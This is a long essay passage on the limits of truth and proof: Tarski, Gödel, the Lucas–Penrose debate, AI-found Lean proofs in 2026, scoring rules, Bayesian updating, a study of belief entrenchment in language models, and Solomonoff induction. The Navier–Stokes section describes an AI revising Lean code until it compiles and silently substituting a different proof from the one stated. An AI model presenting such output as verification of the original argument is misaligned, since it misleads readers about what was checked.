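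The next step is to construct a sentence that refers to itself. A formula with a gap, such as "*x* is even", is neither true nor false until we put a number in the gap. We can put in the formula's own code number. If that number were 812 (the real one would be much longer), we would get "812 is even". We call this *diagonalising* the formula.

Now choose any property B that the language can express, and consider this formula:

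> The result of diagonalising formula number *x* has property B.

Diagonalising is mechanical, so the language can express this formula too, and it has a code number of its own. Suppose that number is 5,000. Diagonalising the formula gives a sentence, which we can call D:

> D: The result of diagonalising formula number 5,000 has property B.

But formula number 5,000 is the one we just diagonalised, and the result was D. So D is true if and only if D (strictly, D's code number) has property B. The same construction works for every property that the language can express, giving a sentence that is true exactly when it has that property. This result is called the diagonal lemma. W. V. Quine found an English sentence that works in much the same way: "Yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation.

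Suppose, finally, that the language of arithmetic contained its own truth predicate, a formula True(*x*) that applied to the code numbers of true sentences and to nothing else. Writing ⌜S⌝ for the code number of S, we would have, for every sentence S,

True(⌜S⌝) if and only if S.

This is the T-schema with code numbers in place of quotation marks. If the language could express True(*x*), it could also express "not True(*x*)", so we could use this as property B. The diagonal lemma would then give us a liar sentence L such that

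L if and only if not True(⌜L⌝).

The T-schema for L is "True(⌜L⌝) if and only if L". Combined with how we constructed L, this implies that L is true if and only if it is not true, which is impossible. We can carry out every other step of the construction, so the supposition must be false, and the language of arithmetic has no truth predicate for itself.

### What the theorem rules out

The same proof shows that a language cannot define truth for all of its own sentences if it has "not", a definite truth value for every sentence, and enough arithmetic to construct the diagonal sentence.

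Truth for arithmetic can be defined in a richer language, such as that of set theory. A logician does this clause by clause. An equation is true if both sides have the same value, "A and B" is true if A and B are both true, and "for every number *x*, A(*x*)" is true if A(0), A(1), A(2) and all the rest are true. The last clause makes the truth of one sentence depend on the truth of infinitely many others. To turn such clauses into a single definition, the logician has to talk about infinite sets of sentences, which is possible in set theory but not in arithmetic. Set theory can't define truth for its own sentences either, so that takes a still richer language.

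*Varieties of truth definitions* (2023) notes that arithmetic can also define truth for limited classes of its own formulas, though not for all of them. For example, it can define truth for sentences with at most ten nested layers of "for every" and "there is". The liar sentence built from this definition has more than ten layers, so the definition doesn't cover it and no contradiction follows.

Tarski's theorem does set a limit on machines. Arithmetic can define anything that an algorithm can compute. If an algorithm could sort every arithmetic sentence correctly into true and false, arithmetic could define its own truth, which the theorem rules out, so no such algorithm exists. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) similarly counts the theorem among the limits on AI models, because a system that reasons in the language of arithmetic cannot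 define a complete truth predicate for its own sentences. But a mathematician who reasons in that language cannot define one either, and nobody has found a person who can sort every arithmetic sentence.

Tarski's theorem gives little support to the claim that the human understanding of truth is too ambiguous to describe mathematically, since its proof doesn't rely on ambiguity. Set theory provides an exact definition of arithmetic truth, though a computer could not use it to sort every arithmetic sentence into true or false. But no single exact definition can cover every language that can express arithmetic, including the language the definition is written in.

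Tarski thought truth was harder to define for everyday language than for arithmetic. He called everyday language universal because it can express anything that any other language can, including claims about its own sentences and their truth. There is therefore no richer language in which to define truth for it. In his 1933 monograph, he doubted that anyone could use "true" consistently in everyday language while keeping the ordinary laws of logic, and he restricted his definition to formal languages. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (1944), he added that a natural language has no exactly specified structure, so the problem of defining truth for it has no precise form.

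These doubts support the argument from formalisation better than the theorem alone does, but they count equally against people. Even if the everyday concept of truth leads to a contradiction, people who have that concept can still find out whether a pond is frozen. It is hard to see why the flaw should stop a machine from doing the same.

### Partial truth and approximate self-knowledge

Logicians have found ways for a language to contain something like its own truth predicate, by giving up one of the assumptions in Tarski's proof.

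In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), Saul Kripke pointed out that ordinary remarks can become paradoxical by bad luck. His example concerned Richard Nixon and Watergate, but the same thing can happen to the child and her brother. Suppose the brother has said one true thing and one false thing about the pond, and then adds, "Everything my sister says about the pond is true." Her only remark about the pond is "Most of what my brother says about the pond is false." If she is right, his last remark is true, which makes most of what he says true and her remark wrong. If she is wrong, his last remark is false, which makes most of what he says false and her remark right. Both remarks are grammatical, so we can't screen out paradoxes by looking at sentences one at a time.

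Kripke therefore let some sentences be neither true nor false. He built up the meaning of "true" in stages. At the start, sentences that contain the word have no truth value, while "The pond is frozen" is false because there is open water. At the next stage, "'The pond is frozen' is true" becomes false too, and then sentences about that sentence get their values. An "or" sentence becomes true as soon as one half is true, and the negation of a sentence without a value has no value either. Once a sentence has a value, it keeps it, so each stage can only add more values. Eventually, perhaps after infinitely many stages, there are none left to add. At this *fixed point*, every sentence S has the same status as "S is true". The liar sentence never gets a value, because it could get one only if it already had one.

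We cannot truthfully say in Kripke's language that the liar sentence is not true, because that claim, like the liar sentence itself, has no truth value there. We have to say it in a richer language, which is why Kripke conceded that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us".

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing truth with probability. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, presented their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The four researchers imagined a reasoner that gives each sentence S a probability ℙ(S) and whose language has a symbol, P, for those probabilities.

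Ideally, the reasoner would know its own probabilities exactly, so that if ℙ(S) = *p*, it would be certain that P(⌜S⌝) = *p*. But the diagonal lemma provides a sentence R such that

R if and only if P(⌜R⌝) < 1.

If ℙ(R) = 1, the reasoner is certain that P(⌜R⌝) = 1, so it is certain that R is false, and ℙ(R) should be 0. If ℙ(R) is less than 1, the reasoner is certain that P(⌜R⌝) < 1, which is equivalent to R, so ℙ(R) should be 1. The reasoner therefore cannot know its own probabilities exactly.

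The four researchers required only approximate self-knowledge. For all fractions *a* and *b*,

if *a* < ℙ(S) < *b*, then ℙ(*a* < P(⌜S⌝) < *b*) = 1.

Now ℙ(R) can be 1 without a contradiction. For each fraction below 1, such as 0.99 or 0.999, the reasoner is certain that P(⌜R⌝) is above it. The reasoner is also certain of R, so it is certain that P(⌜R⌝) is below 1. This last belief is wrong, but by less than any positive fraction. The researchers proved that a coherent assignment of probabilities with this property exists. Their proof doesn't show how to compute this assignment, so nobody can yet use the proof to build the reasoner.

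*How to express self-referential probability* combines the two approaches by applying Kripke's construction to probabilities. For some sentences, the system may then affirm only that the probability is somewhere from 0 to 1.

Using probability doesn't always avoid the limit set by Tarski's theorem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probability functions that give every arithmetical truth probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. If such a function could be defined in arithmetic, "has a probability above ½" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which the theorem rules out.

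### Gödel's theorem

Truth and proof differ in an important way, because arithmetic can define what it is for a sentence to have a proof. A formal system F consists of axioms and rules that are exact enough for a computer to check any supposed proof. Since checking is mechanical, the language of arithmetic can express "sentence number *x* has a proof in F", and also "sentence number *x* has no proof in F". Applying the diagonal lemma to the second of these gives Gödel's sentence G:

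G if and only if G has no proof in F.

Suppose F could prove G. F contains enough arithmetic to verify that proof, so it could also prove that a proof of G exists. That amounts to proving "not G", so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, G has no proof in F, which means that G is true.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem generalises this. Every consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetic sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. (Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that F can't refute G. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for it in 1936 by using a different sentence.)

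F can also carry out the reasoning two paragraphs back, so it can prove "If F is consistent, then G". If it could prove its own consistency too, it could prove G, but it can't prove G if it is consistent. This gives the second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system with basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) expresses a system's consistency as the statement that it has no proof of 0 ≠ 0.

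### Does a mathematician see what a machine cannot?

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a mathematician is a machine.
2. Then there is a formal system F that proves exactly the arithmetic sentences she can prove.
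3. F is consistent.
4. So F cannot prove its Gödel sentence G.
5. But the mathematician can see that G is true.
6. So she can prove something that F cannot, and she is not that machine.

Every formal system of this kind has its own Gödel sentence, so the argument, if it works, applies to every machine.

Treating a machine as a formal system assumes that it prints theorems and never takes one back. A chatbot may give one answer today and the opposite answer tomorrow, so its answers are not the theorems of any consistent system. Alan Turing anticipated this in a 1947 lecture, when he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". If the mathematician is a machine that makes mistakes and corrects some of them, Gödel's theorem does not identify a truth beyond her.

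Lucas recognised that people contradict themselves, but replied that an inconsistent system can prove any sentence, while a person who notices a contradiction gives up a claim. He thought human inconsistencies were more like malfunctions than part of the program. But a program can also withdraw a claim when it finds a contradiction, and people can miss contradictions even in work they have examined carefully. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a few logical laws before Bertrand Russell told him, in 1902, that they were inconsistent.

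In *Minds and Machines* (1960), Hilary Putnam made the best-known objection to the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. She can prove "If F is consistent, then G", but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. She may well know this about a small system such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. But the F in the argument has to reproduce everything she can prove, and it might be an enormous program whose consistency she has no way to establish.

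Lucas answered that he didn't need to establish consistency himself. He treated the argument as a contest in which the mechanist, who thinks that minds are machines, proposes a particular machine as a model of Lucas's mind, and Lucas asks whether it is consistent. If the mechanist says no, the machine isn't a believable model. If he says yes, Lucas takes his word for it and asserts G. But the mechanist can honestly say that he doesn't know. And if Lucas can rely on the mechanist's word, a programmer can add "F is consistent" to the machine's axioms, and then the machine can prove G too.

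The enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence, so Lucas can ask his question again, and the programmer can add another axiom. Solomon Feferman, building on work by Turing, proved in 1962 that repeatedly adding axioms of a related, stronger kind can make every truth of arithmetic provable. But the additions must follow the right path through infinitely many stages. No algorithm can always find that path, and nobody has shown that people can find it either.

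In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), Paul Benacerraf showed that the argument establishes only that the mathematician cannot at once be a machine, know exactly which machine she is, and know that this machine proves only truths. The mechanist can accept this and say that she doesn't know which machine she is. This is a small concession, since nobody currently knows this about themselves.

Penrose thought he could answer the objection that F might be too complicated to know. Even if a mind were a hopelessly complicated program, it might have come from a learning procedure simple enough to write down, and the argument could start from that procedure. This reply is more interesting now than it was in 1994, because engineers make language models in this way. But their experience seems to count against it, since they can know a model's training procedure in full and still not know whether its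 output is consistent, let alone true.

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument. Suppose a mathematician knows that F captures everything she finds unassailably true. She trusts her own beliefs, so she trusts F, and also F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F". She concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But she reached this conclusion by assuming she is F, so F′ should already prove it, which is impossible if F′ is consistent. Penrose concludes that she cannot know she is F.

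David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from the reasoner's certainty that all her own unassailable beliefs are true, which can lead to a contradiction even if she doesn't suppose that she is a machine. Löb's theorem, which *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* also covers, sets a related limit on formal systems. Such a system can prove "If S has a proof, then S" only for sentences S that it can already prove. So it can't guarantee its own reliability in general, and Chalmers's reply suggests that an idealised human reasoner can't either.

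Feferman reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* in 1995 and found technical errors in how Penrose handled consistency and soundness. He thought Penrose could repair them. His more basic objection was that mathematicians work by guessing, trying special cases, using analogies and correcting themselves, not by deriving theorems from fixed axioms. Even if a formal system matched everything they could prove, this would not show how they find their proofs. Feferman thought it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, but he did not think Penrose's use of Gödel strengthened the case against it.

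Penrose accepted many of the corrections but replied that his conclusion still held, because it concerned what mathematicians could recognise as true in principle, after correcting their mistakes. This is a fair way to set aside carelessness, but it doesn't show a mathematician whether her current beliefs would survive correction. She needs to know that before she can use them to assert G.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that no human proof can settle. Both might be true. Gödel hoped for the first but did not claim to have proved it. He also allowed that a machine might match human mathematical intuition without anyone being able to prove that it did.

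The theorems therefore do not separate people from machines. They limit any reasoner whose results an algorithm could list, and whether human mathematicians are such reasoners is the point in dispute. Given the same axioms, a person and a computer can both prove that G follows from the consistency of F, and both need a further reason to believe that F is consistent. That reason might be a proof in a stronger system or decades of use without a contradiction, and people can give either one to a computer.

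### What AI had proved by the end of 2026

For decades, this debate concerned ideal machines, but by 2026 real machines were producing proofs that mathematicians had to take seriously. Many of these proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which every step is explicit enough for a computer to check. *Lean*, a presentation on machine-checked proofs, explains that a user needs to trust only a small checking program called the kernel, not the person or machine that wrote the proof.

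The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, for instance because its speed becomes infinite somewhere. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had found the proof. OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a version of the proof in Lean.

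Mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the result was correct because the Lean code compiled, although several found the paper almost unreadable. A month later, The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reported that mathematicians still disagreed about whether OpenAI had solved the problem. One reason is that the proof adds an outside force designed to make the flow break down, as Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* explains. The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force, but critics consider the case without one the central question.

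There is also a dispute about what the Lean check covers. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) opens with an example in which a user claimed that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1 because it equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The claim is true but the reason is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the first expression is 1 and the second is −1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors instead. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might think Lean had verified the user's argument.

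They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper states a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean code proves. Elsewhere, both the estimate and the method of proof differ. This can happen when an AI keeps revising the Lean code until it compiles, because nothing in that process checks whether the code still follows the paper. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't say that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the code doesn't verify the paper's proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

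Bastounis and colleagues also claim to prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities is harder than deciding whether a program will stop. For example, the phrase "the step at which this program stops" refers to something only if the program does stop. The result concerns a method that would work for every possible text, and human translators don't have one either. When a particular paper is ambiguous, a person or a program can ask the author what it means.

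On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Hindustan Times reported that on October 26 OpenAI announced proofs about three more long-standing problems, but withheld one of them while a committee of physicists decided what to do with it.

The most thoroughly checked result came in November. The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Their positions determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average distribution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

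The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the Riemann Hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Nobody could have adjusted that statement to make the proof easier, because Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before the proof existed. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that independently written kernels accepted the whole proof.

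| Claim | Announced by | Evidence | What was unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes flows can break down under an outside force | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean code that compiles | Whether the written proof is correct |
| Results in 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, 6 October | Lean proofs for many | The results without Lean proofs |
| The Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension; the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI, 26 October | AI output released to experts | What the results mean, which experts were starting to work out |
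| Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics, exists mathematically | OpenAI, 26 October | None public; OpenAI withheld a 1,147-page proof | Whether the proof is correct |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude, 20 November | Lean proof that several independent checkers accept | How the proof works, in terms people can follow |
| Navier–Stokes flows can break down without an outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | A paper by the two mathematicians | Everything, since no outsider had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported the claim |

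Gödel's second theorem applies to these checks too. Lean's rules are a formal system, so if they are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency. The Lean and Mathlib communities point out that two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but this guarantee is relative to set theory. Anyone who relies on it has to trust set theory, which can't prove its own consistency either. Mathematicians and Claude are both in this situation, which Putnam described.

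### Proof and insight

These results refute the popular idea that machines can calculate but only human insight can reach deep mathematical truths, though they don't show that machines work without people. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement and found a substitute for a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. But he credits Claude with the crucial steps.

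Lean proofs don't refute Lucas or Penrose directly, because they are proofs in a formal system, and the Gödel sentence for Lean's rules can't be proved using only those rules. But nearly everything human mathematicians have proved can also be proved in set theory, which is itself a formal system, so their record provides no clear case of people seeing a truth that a machine could not.

The successes do show that people can know a mathematical statement is true without seeing why. Alpöge has not published a version of the proof that people can read, and he described a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". So he believes those parts for much the same reason as everyone else, which is that the code passed the checks.

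Mathematicians want more than certainty from a proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also values proofs for the understanding they impart. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but expected that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The Institute offers a million dollars for each of these problems, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

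It is less clear whether Claude saw why the hypothesis is true. The kernel did not, because it only checks that each step follows the rules. But somebody or something had to pick those steps out from among a vast number of useless ones, which takes at least some of the judgement about promising approaches that Polanyi thought no rule could capture. The choice of steps is therefore better evidence of mathematical insight than the successful check, though it doesn't show whether the model understood the proof or was only very good at manipulating symbols.

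Mathematics is also unusually well suited to truth-seeking by machines. No algorithm can decide every question in arithmetic, but a simple one can check a finished proof, so an AI can try one approach after another and reliably tell when one has worked. No such checker exists for a claim like "The pond is frozen", because a camera may be dirty, a witness may be mistaken, and the answer may change with tomorrow's weather.

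## Can the search for truth be written as an algorithm?

Outside mathematics, people search for truth by gathering evidence, weighing it and deciding how confident to be. Mathematicians and philosophers have proposed exact rules for each step. These rules do not define truth and need only a way to record how things turned out, such as a 1 if a pond froze and a 0 if it didn't.

### Scoring a belief

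Suppose the child thinks there is a 70% chance that the pond will be frozen tomorrow, and her father offers to score her forecast. He uses the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. If she says 0.7 and the pond freezes, her penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it doesn't freeze, her penalty is 0.7² = 0.49. Given what she believes, she expects an average penalty of

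0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she reports 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. If she claims certainty by reporting 1, the penalty is 0 if the pond freezes and 1 if it doesn't, so her expected penalty is 0.30. For any report *r*, the expected penalty is 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)², which is lowest when she reports what she believes. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If her father did not square the difference, she would get an average penalty of 0.42 for an honest 0.7 and only 0.30 for falsely claiming certainty, so she would learn to exaggerate. (Exams that give no credit for "I don't know" similarly encourage guessing.) The penalty used in the first stage of language-model training is also a proper rule, though it scores predictions about text.

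A proper score gives the child a reason to be honest and to go and look. If she could see the pond before answering, she would expect a penalty of zero. But the score doesn't determine how confident the evidence should make her.

### Changing a belief

From her window the child can't see the ice, but she can see whether a duck is swimming at the far end. Suppose one is there on 10% of mornings when the pond is frozen, because a small patch stays open, and on 60% of mornings when it isn't. Out of 100 mornings like this one, she expects the pond to be frozen on 70, and to see a duck on 7 of those. On the other 30, she expects to see a duck on 18. So the probability that the pond is frozen falls to 7/25 = 0.28 if she sees a duck, and rises to 63/75 = 0.84 if she doesn't. Revising a probability in this way is called Bayesian updating, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes.

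Before she looks, she can work out the average of the beliefs she might end up with:

0.25 × 0.28 + 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.70.

This is exactly what she already believes, and the same holds for any evidence she might collect. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If she expected to become more confident on average, she should be more confident now. The child can still predict that her confidence will probably rise, because the likely rise is only 0.14 and is balanced by a smaller chance of a 0.42 fall. The property is therefore often summarised nearly, but not quite, correctly as the claim that a rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of her next change of mind.

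She can also calculate that checking for the duck would reduce her expected Brier penalty from 0.21 to about 0.15. A program can do the same calculation for every observation it could make and choose the most useful one. Bayesian updating and a proper scoring rule therefore provide an algorithm for gathering and weighing evidence, at least for small problems like this.

But her result depends on the probability she started with. If her brother started at 0.1 and also saw no duck, he would end up at 0.2, while she is at 0.84, and neither has made a mistake. If he started at 0, no evidence would ever change his mind. On the usual Bayesian view, which Sterkenburg (2026) describes in *Solomonoff induction*, rationality requires people's degrees of belief to be consistent with each other and to change in the right way, but it doesn't determine which probabilities they should start with, and nobody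 can justify that choice absolutely.

### Do language models change their minds rationally?

The martingale property gives researchers a way to test reasoning even where nobody knows the right answer. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, asked language models to reason about yes-or-no questions in steps. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the steps and gave a probability for "yes" after each one. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the changes:

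change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error.

The Martingale Score is the estimate of β₁. For a rational reasoner, it should be about zero. A positive score means that the model tends to move further towards whatever it already favoured, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, for example, a model's belief will, on average, move 0.05 further upwards on a question where it started at 0.9 than on one where it started at 0.4.

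The questions came from three domains. Some were forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The rest asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Each model either reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself. Its prompt either gave no special instructions, told it to be self-critical, or told it to argue only for what it already believed.

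When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and instructions had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. Each score covers a single step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Asking for self-criticism made little difference. Across all the experiments, the average was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with none, and 0.082 when the researchers told the model to argue for its existing belief. DeepSeek R1 showed less entrenchment than the others.

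In the researchers' analysis, debate reduced entrenchment overall, but the results varied by domain. On forecasting questions, none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. On paper reviews, 13 of the 18 were higher than the same model's score when it reasoned alone with the same instructions.

On the forecasting questions, greater entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. Combinations with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always answering 0.5. Those with a Martingale Score of about 0.04 did worse than this baseline. He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate this link for paper reviews, perhaps because conference decisions are noisy. Accuracy can't be checked for the r/ChangeMyView opinions because they have no agreed answers.

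A positive score could partly reflect how easily one-sided reasoning persuades the second model, because that model was instructed to give its own opinion after reading each step. Other judges, including two people, mostly agreed with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88), but they read the same one-sided reasoning. The results are also limited to models from 2024 and 2025 that couldn't look anything up.

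He and colleagues present the score as a useful proxy for truth-seeking, but warn that truth-seeking "may not be a single metric to optimize against". They suggest being Bayesian could be one target and coherence another. Using their score alone would be risky because a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score of zero.

### Starting with every hypothesis

In 1964 the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed avoiding the choice of starting assumptions by starting with all of them. Suppose the child records each morning as 1 if the pond is frozen and 0 if it isn't. She gives equal weight to three hypotheses: the pond is always frozen, it alternates between frozen and open, or each morning is like a coin toss. Two frozen mornings in a row rule out alternation, leaving "always frozen" with a probability of 0.8 and the coin toss with 0.2. Her probability for a third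 frozen morning is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

In general, a mixture of hypotheses gives a record *x* the probability

ξ(*x*) = ∑ *w*ᵢ μᵢ(*x*),

where μᵢ(*x*) is the probability of the record according to hypothesis *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that hypothesis's starting weight. Solomonoff's mixture includes every pattern that a computer program could produce, including patterns with an element of chance, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

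Suppose we score each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The mixture's total penalty can then exceed that of any hypothesis in it by at most −log *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is that hypothesis's starting weight. For a starting weight of one in a thousand, the limit is about 6.9, whether the record covers a week or a million years. So if any program can predict the pond well, the mixture will soon do almost as well.

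*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that patterns a computer can produce cover essentially any natural environment we could imagine. Sterkenburg is more cautious because the claim that nature is computable is hard to evaluate.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The more serious problem is that no program can carry out Solomonoff's method. In 1963 Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument to show that Carnap's plan for a logic of induction could not produce a universal learning machine. Sterkenburg gives a short version that applies to any computable predictor:

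1. Take any program that looks at the record so far and gives a probability that the next entry will be 1.
2. Run the program. If it gives 1 a probability of 0.5 or less, make the next entry 1. Otherwise make it 0.
3. Repeat this for every entry.

The program never assigns a probability above 0.5 to what happens next, so it never learns the pattern. But the pattern is computable, because we have just described how to compute it. Another program could therefore predict every entry.

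For example, suppose a predictor estimates the probability of ice as (frozen mornings + 1) / (all mornings + 2). Its estimate begins at 1/2, so the first entry is 1. The estimate rises to 2/3, so the next entry is 0. It then returns to 1/2, so the next entry is 1. The sequence that defeats this predictor is therefore 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., a pattern that a person would easily spot. We could add a rule for alternating sequences, but a different sequence would defeat the improved program, just as a formal system with an extra axiom has a new Gödel sentence.

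Solomonoff's mixture escapes Putnam's argument only because it is uncomputable. A computer can approximate it by running more programs for longer, but can't compute how close the approximation is. Anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point. Sterkenburg points out that if a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

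Neth (2022) adds in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that which programs count as short depends on the programming language. Supporters can answer that different languages lead to the same predictions in the long run, but computable approximations don't have that guarantee. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* found a similar conflict between a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a machine can compute. It also found that a weaker set of rules for probability made the probabilities definable in arithmetic but still not computable.

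People face the same limit if a computer could in principle reproduce their predictions. If it couldn't, there may be no program that generates the sequence that defeats a particular person, but the sequence still exists. In it, the pond is open whenever she thinks it is probably frozen. So nobody can predict every possible sequence. An uncomputable mind might still learn every *computable* one, but people show no sign of this, since they can't predict the output of even a short program for generating pseudorandom numbers.

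The theorem also has limited relevance to ponds, because its sequence is designed to make one particular predictor fail, and a pond doesn't freeze or thaw in response to a forecast. A machine can be excellent at forecasting the world we live in even if it would fail in some other worlds we can describe.

### Finding the truth without knowing it

Formal learning theory studies whether, for a given question, some method is guaranteed to reach the right answer eventually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised 2026) traces this approach to Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold.

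An ornithologist wants to know whether all ravens are black and examines them one by one. If she uses a bold method, she answers "yes" after the first black raven and changes to "no" if she sees a raven of another colour. If she uses a sceptical method, she answers "no" when she sees a raven of another colour and otherwise gives no answer. The bold method always leads her eventually to the right answer about the ravens she will see, but the sceptical method never does if they are all black. However, even with the bold method she may never know that she has reached the truth, because the next raven could always be white. William James's phrase for this was that "no bell tolls".

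Schulte's *Means-Ends Epistemology* presents this kind of convergence as a precise form of Peirce's idea that inquiry can settle on the truth without ever reaching certainty.

Some questions have no reliable method even in this weak sense. Suppose we want to know whether the pond will ever freeze for the last time, and we can watch it forever. Any reliable method must output "yes" after enough winters without ice, since the ice may have gone for good. But the pond could freeze the next winter, stay open until the method outputs "yes" again, and then freeze again. If this cycle repeats forever, the pond never stops freezing for good, yet the method keeps returning to the wrong answer. The argument doesn't assume that the method is computable, so it applies to people as much as to machines.

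The philosopher Kevin Kelly proved that a question can be reliably answered in this way exactly when each possible answer amounts to a list, perhaps an endless one, of refutable claims joined by "or". A claim is refutable if, whenever it is false, a finite number of observations will eventually show this. "The pond will freeze for the last time" passes the test, because it means "there is no ice after this winter, or none after next winter", and so on. "The pond will keep freezing for ever" fails because it can't be written as such a list. Background knowledge can make such a question answerable. If climate scientists knew that the pond could never freeze again once the average temperature reached a certain level, and that it would never stop freezing otherwise, we could wait to see whether the temperature reached that level.

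Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) contains a similar result about learning a language from correct sentences alone. No method is guaranteed to work if the possibilities include every language with finitely many sentences and at least one with infinitely many. Once the learner settles on the infinite language, the true language might contain only the sentences the learner has heard so far. Children do learn languages, so they presumably start with some restrictions on what a language can be.

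An old objection to long-run guarantees is that they allow any behaviour in the short run. An ornithologist could insist for years that a white raven is about to appear and still reach the truth in the end. Learning theorists reply by adding a second aim, which is to change one's mind as few times as possible. The bold method of assuming that all ravens are black until a white one appears needs at most one change. The stubborn ornithologist may need two, because she must eventually accept that all ravens are black if black ones keep appearing, and would have to change her mind again if a white one then appeared. In many problems, this aim favours the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

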